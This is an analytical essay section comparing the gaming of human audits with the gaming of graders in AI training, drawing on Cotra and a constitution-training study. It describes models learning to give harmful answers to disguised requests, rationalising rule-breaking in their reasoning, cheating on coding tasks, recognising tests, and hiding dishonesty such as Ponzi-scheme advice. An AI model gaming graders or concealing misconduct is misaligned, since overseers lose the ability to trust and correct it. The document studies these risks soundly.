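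Training changes a model's motives, or whatever it has in place of motives, and the change remains after the grading ends. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested how well a model keeps its character when training rewards behavior that contradicts it. They first taught gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of the OpenAI model described earlier, to follow a written constitution of five rules, which included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. Then they rewarded the model for breaking one of the five.

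One experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as math problems. The original gpt-oss-20b, which had no constitution, gave harmful answers to 8% of new disguised requests before this training and 82% after 60 steps. The models with a constitution reached 60% after 60 steps and had roughly caught up after 120. When the researchers also kept rewarding the models for following the constitution on other prompts, the rate still reached 65%. Reminding the models of their constitution afterwards did not bring the rate close to its starting level.

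The character training did have a lasting effect. After a separate round of training that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, models with a constitution still cheated less than gpt-oss-20b on unrelated written tasks. But the character training also changed how they justified misconduct. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued in their written reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a homemade knife was only a small weapon. gpt-oss-20b did this before 34% of its harmful answers.

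A habit that outlasts its reward isn't proof of a new motive, as the day-care parents showed. A model that keeps cheating may have come to value cheating, or it may believe that a grader is still rewarding it. Højmark and colleagues' method, which teaches copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader, can help tell these two explanations apart, but nobody could run that test on the parents.

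Because training can change a model's dispositions, studies of people probably understate how much a changing set of graders could alter a model. Accurate graders might instill honest habits that last after the grading ends, which inspections seldom achieve with restaurants, but flawed graders might make gaming just as persistent. The quality of graders therefore matters more for models than the quality of inspectors does for people.

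### Three audit firms or a million attempts

A company that changes auditors every ten years works with about three audit firms in thirty years, whereas Cotra describes a model in training as being scored millions or billions of times.

Suppose one in 10,000 attempts finds a trick that fools the grader. A company that tries something new at each of thirty yearly audits has a 0.3% chance of ever finding it. A model that makes a million attempts should produce it about 100 times by chance alone, and each time, training makes the model more likely to produce it again.

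This is a reason to expect more gaming of every kind, including a general skill at reading evaluators. Companies that show no sign of such a skill after a few rotations may have had too little practice to develop it. In repeated audits of supplier factories, reported violations kept falling until at least the fourth audit. Those audits may be a better guide than accounting records, although the factories may really have improved.

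Comparing raw numbers exaggerates the difference, however. A company gets an explanation of what its auditor found, can discuss it for months and can hire someone who used to work for an audit firm, while a model often gets only a score. A model may also learn a lot about one kind of grader from a million attempts but little about how to work out what a new one rewards.

### Colleagues, customers and courts

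A company can't game an audit without the help or silence of its employees. If five people know about a fraud and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With twenty people it is 12%. Inspectors benefit from such reports. Researchers found that nursing-home inspectors received a useful tip on almost every visit.

A single model has no colleagues who might object. A developer could run several copies, but copies share the same dispositions, so if one would stay silent about misconduct, the others probably would too. Cotra notes that optimists want to reward models for exposing each other's misconduct, which might work with sycophants because they want approval. Pessimists reply that schemers don't care about approval and would do better by cooperating with one another. A model's written reasoning can sometimes expose misconduct, as an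 employee's tip would, but it doesn't always reveal why the model acted as it did.

People also answer to customers, courts and neighbors as well as to their evaluator. In Jin and Lee's restaurant model, these pressures were the outside cost. Removing it from the earlier example with three rotating inspectors lowers effort from 0.3 to 0.2 on each inspected item, and from 0.1 to zero on item D, which nobody checks:

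effort on each inspected item = (6 × 1/3 + 0)/10 = 0.2

effort on D = 0/10 = 0

A model in training is closer to the restaurant that faces no outside consequences. Users may complain about the finished product and courts may punish the developer, but this affects the model only if the developer responds with new training. Because the model has no colleagues and faces no outside consequences of its own, gaming is a greater danger for models than the human evidence suggests, especially where every grader has the same blind spot.

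### What a model knows before its first grade

The restaurant's effort on D falls to zero only because it has no other reason to clean. Cotra's simplified account begins with a network whose connections have random strengths, but today's language models already have habits when reinforcement learning begins, because they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing. That writing includes descriptions of people doing careful work that nobody checks, but also advice on passing exams, complaints about lazy graders and accounts of how companies deceive inspectors.

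Cotra warns that models could have motives as strange as those of "alien employees". Initial training on human text should make such motives somewhat less likely, but later training can still produce motives that no human employee would have.

Whether training favors reward-seeking or honest work depends on what the model tries first. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which reward-seeking takes over much sooner if it is already fairly common. Text about grading might make it common. But if the model is more inclined to do honest work, and that work scores well enough, training will mostly reinforce it.

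Developers can add to this starting knowledge, as Khursheed and colleagues did with invented documents about the constitution. Somewhat discouragingly, a model that had learned a constitution without the rule against harm resisted the later training about as well as the others, so that rule wasn't what slowed the misconduct. Giving reasons for the constitution's rules also made little difference.

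### Hidden graders and identical copies

Some differences favor the developer. A company preparing its accounts can hardly avoid finding out who will audit them, but a developer can give a model a task without saying who or what will score it, and can choose the grader after the model has finished. If the model can't infer the grader from the task, tricks aimed at one grader are unlikely to work.

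A developer can copy a model and experiment on the copies. This is more useful than checking an applicant's references, which the child in Cotra's story can't do either. Khursheed and colleagues gave copies of the same model different constitutions, put them through the same opposing training, and repeated the runs to see how much the results depended on chance. Gneezy and Rustichini had to compare different day-care centers with different parents, and nobody can repeat a company's last decade with a different auditor.

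These advantages make rotation easier to design, and its effects easier to measure, than with people. But the measurements can still mislead if the models recognize the test. Two copies that both notice an artificial test may behave equally well in it and very differently elsewhere, much as Volkswagen's rigged diesel cars passed emissions tests on rollers but exceeded the limits on the road.

### Graders who know less than the model

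Auditors have training similar to that of the accountants they check, but the child in Cotra's analogy is far less capable than the applicants, and she expects developers to end up in the same position with very powerful models. In one of her examples, a model that gives financial advice earns approval when its customers make money, and it learns to put them into Ponzi schemes whose returns look excellent. When the developers discover this, they can give such advice a very low score. Cotra doubts that anyone could then tell whether the model had become honest or had learned to hide its dishonesty.

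Variety helps less when the graders are weak. A hundred eight-year-olds with different tastes would all fail to recognize a Ponzi scheme. So if models become more capable than their graders, rotating the graders will do less to prevent gaming than rotating human auditors does, and even that has only mild benefits.

This doesn't apply equally to every task, because checking is sometimes much easier than doing. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two numbers multiply to a third, however hard it was to find them. Cotra describes a disagreement between optimists and pessimists about what graders can't check. Optimists think that rewarding honest answers to checkable questions will probably produce a model that is also honest when people are confused. Pessimists think that kind of honesty would be an unnatural result of training, and that the model is more likely to only appear honest.

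### What holds for people and models

Shared blind spots persist despite all of these differences because they depend on what the evaluators check, not on who is being checked. Cotra illustrates this with an invented object, the thneeb. If every thneeb in the training examples is red and has the same shape, a network will usually learn to look for red things, while a person would go by the shape. Both rules score perfectly on red thneebs, so adding a million more of them, or a hundred new graders who all use them, won't show which rule the network has learned, but a single blue thneeb would. Similarly, the restaurant's item D stays dirty until somebody puts it on a checklist.

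Whether the evaluator can be identified also matters for both people and models. A manager prepares for an inspector by thinking ahead, and a model may do the same, but it doesn't have to. In the experiment with disguised requests, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded harmful answers only when the request looked like a math problem, and penalized them otherwise. That training made gpt-oss-20b answer most of the disguised requests but barely changed its response to plain ones. A recognizable style was enough to make the behavior depend on the kind of request. If each grader in a rotation comes with its own style of task, training could likewise teach a model a different trick for each grader, even if the model never reasons about who is grading it.
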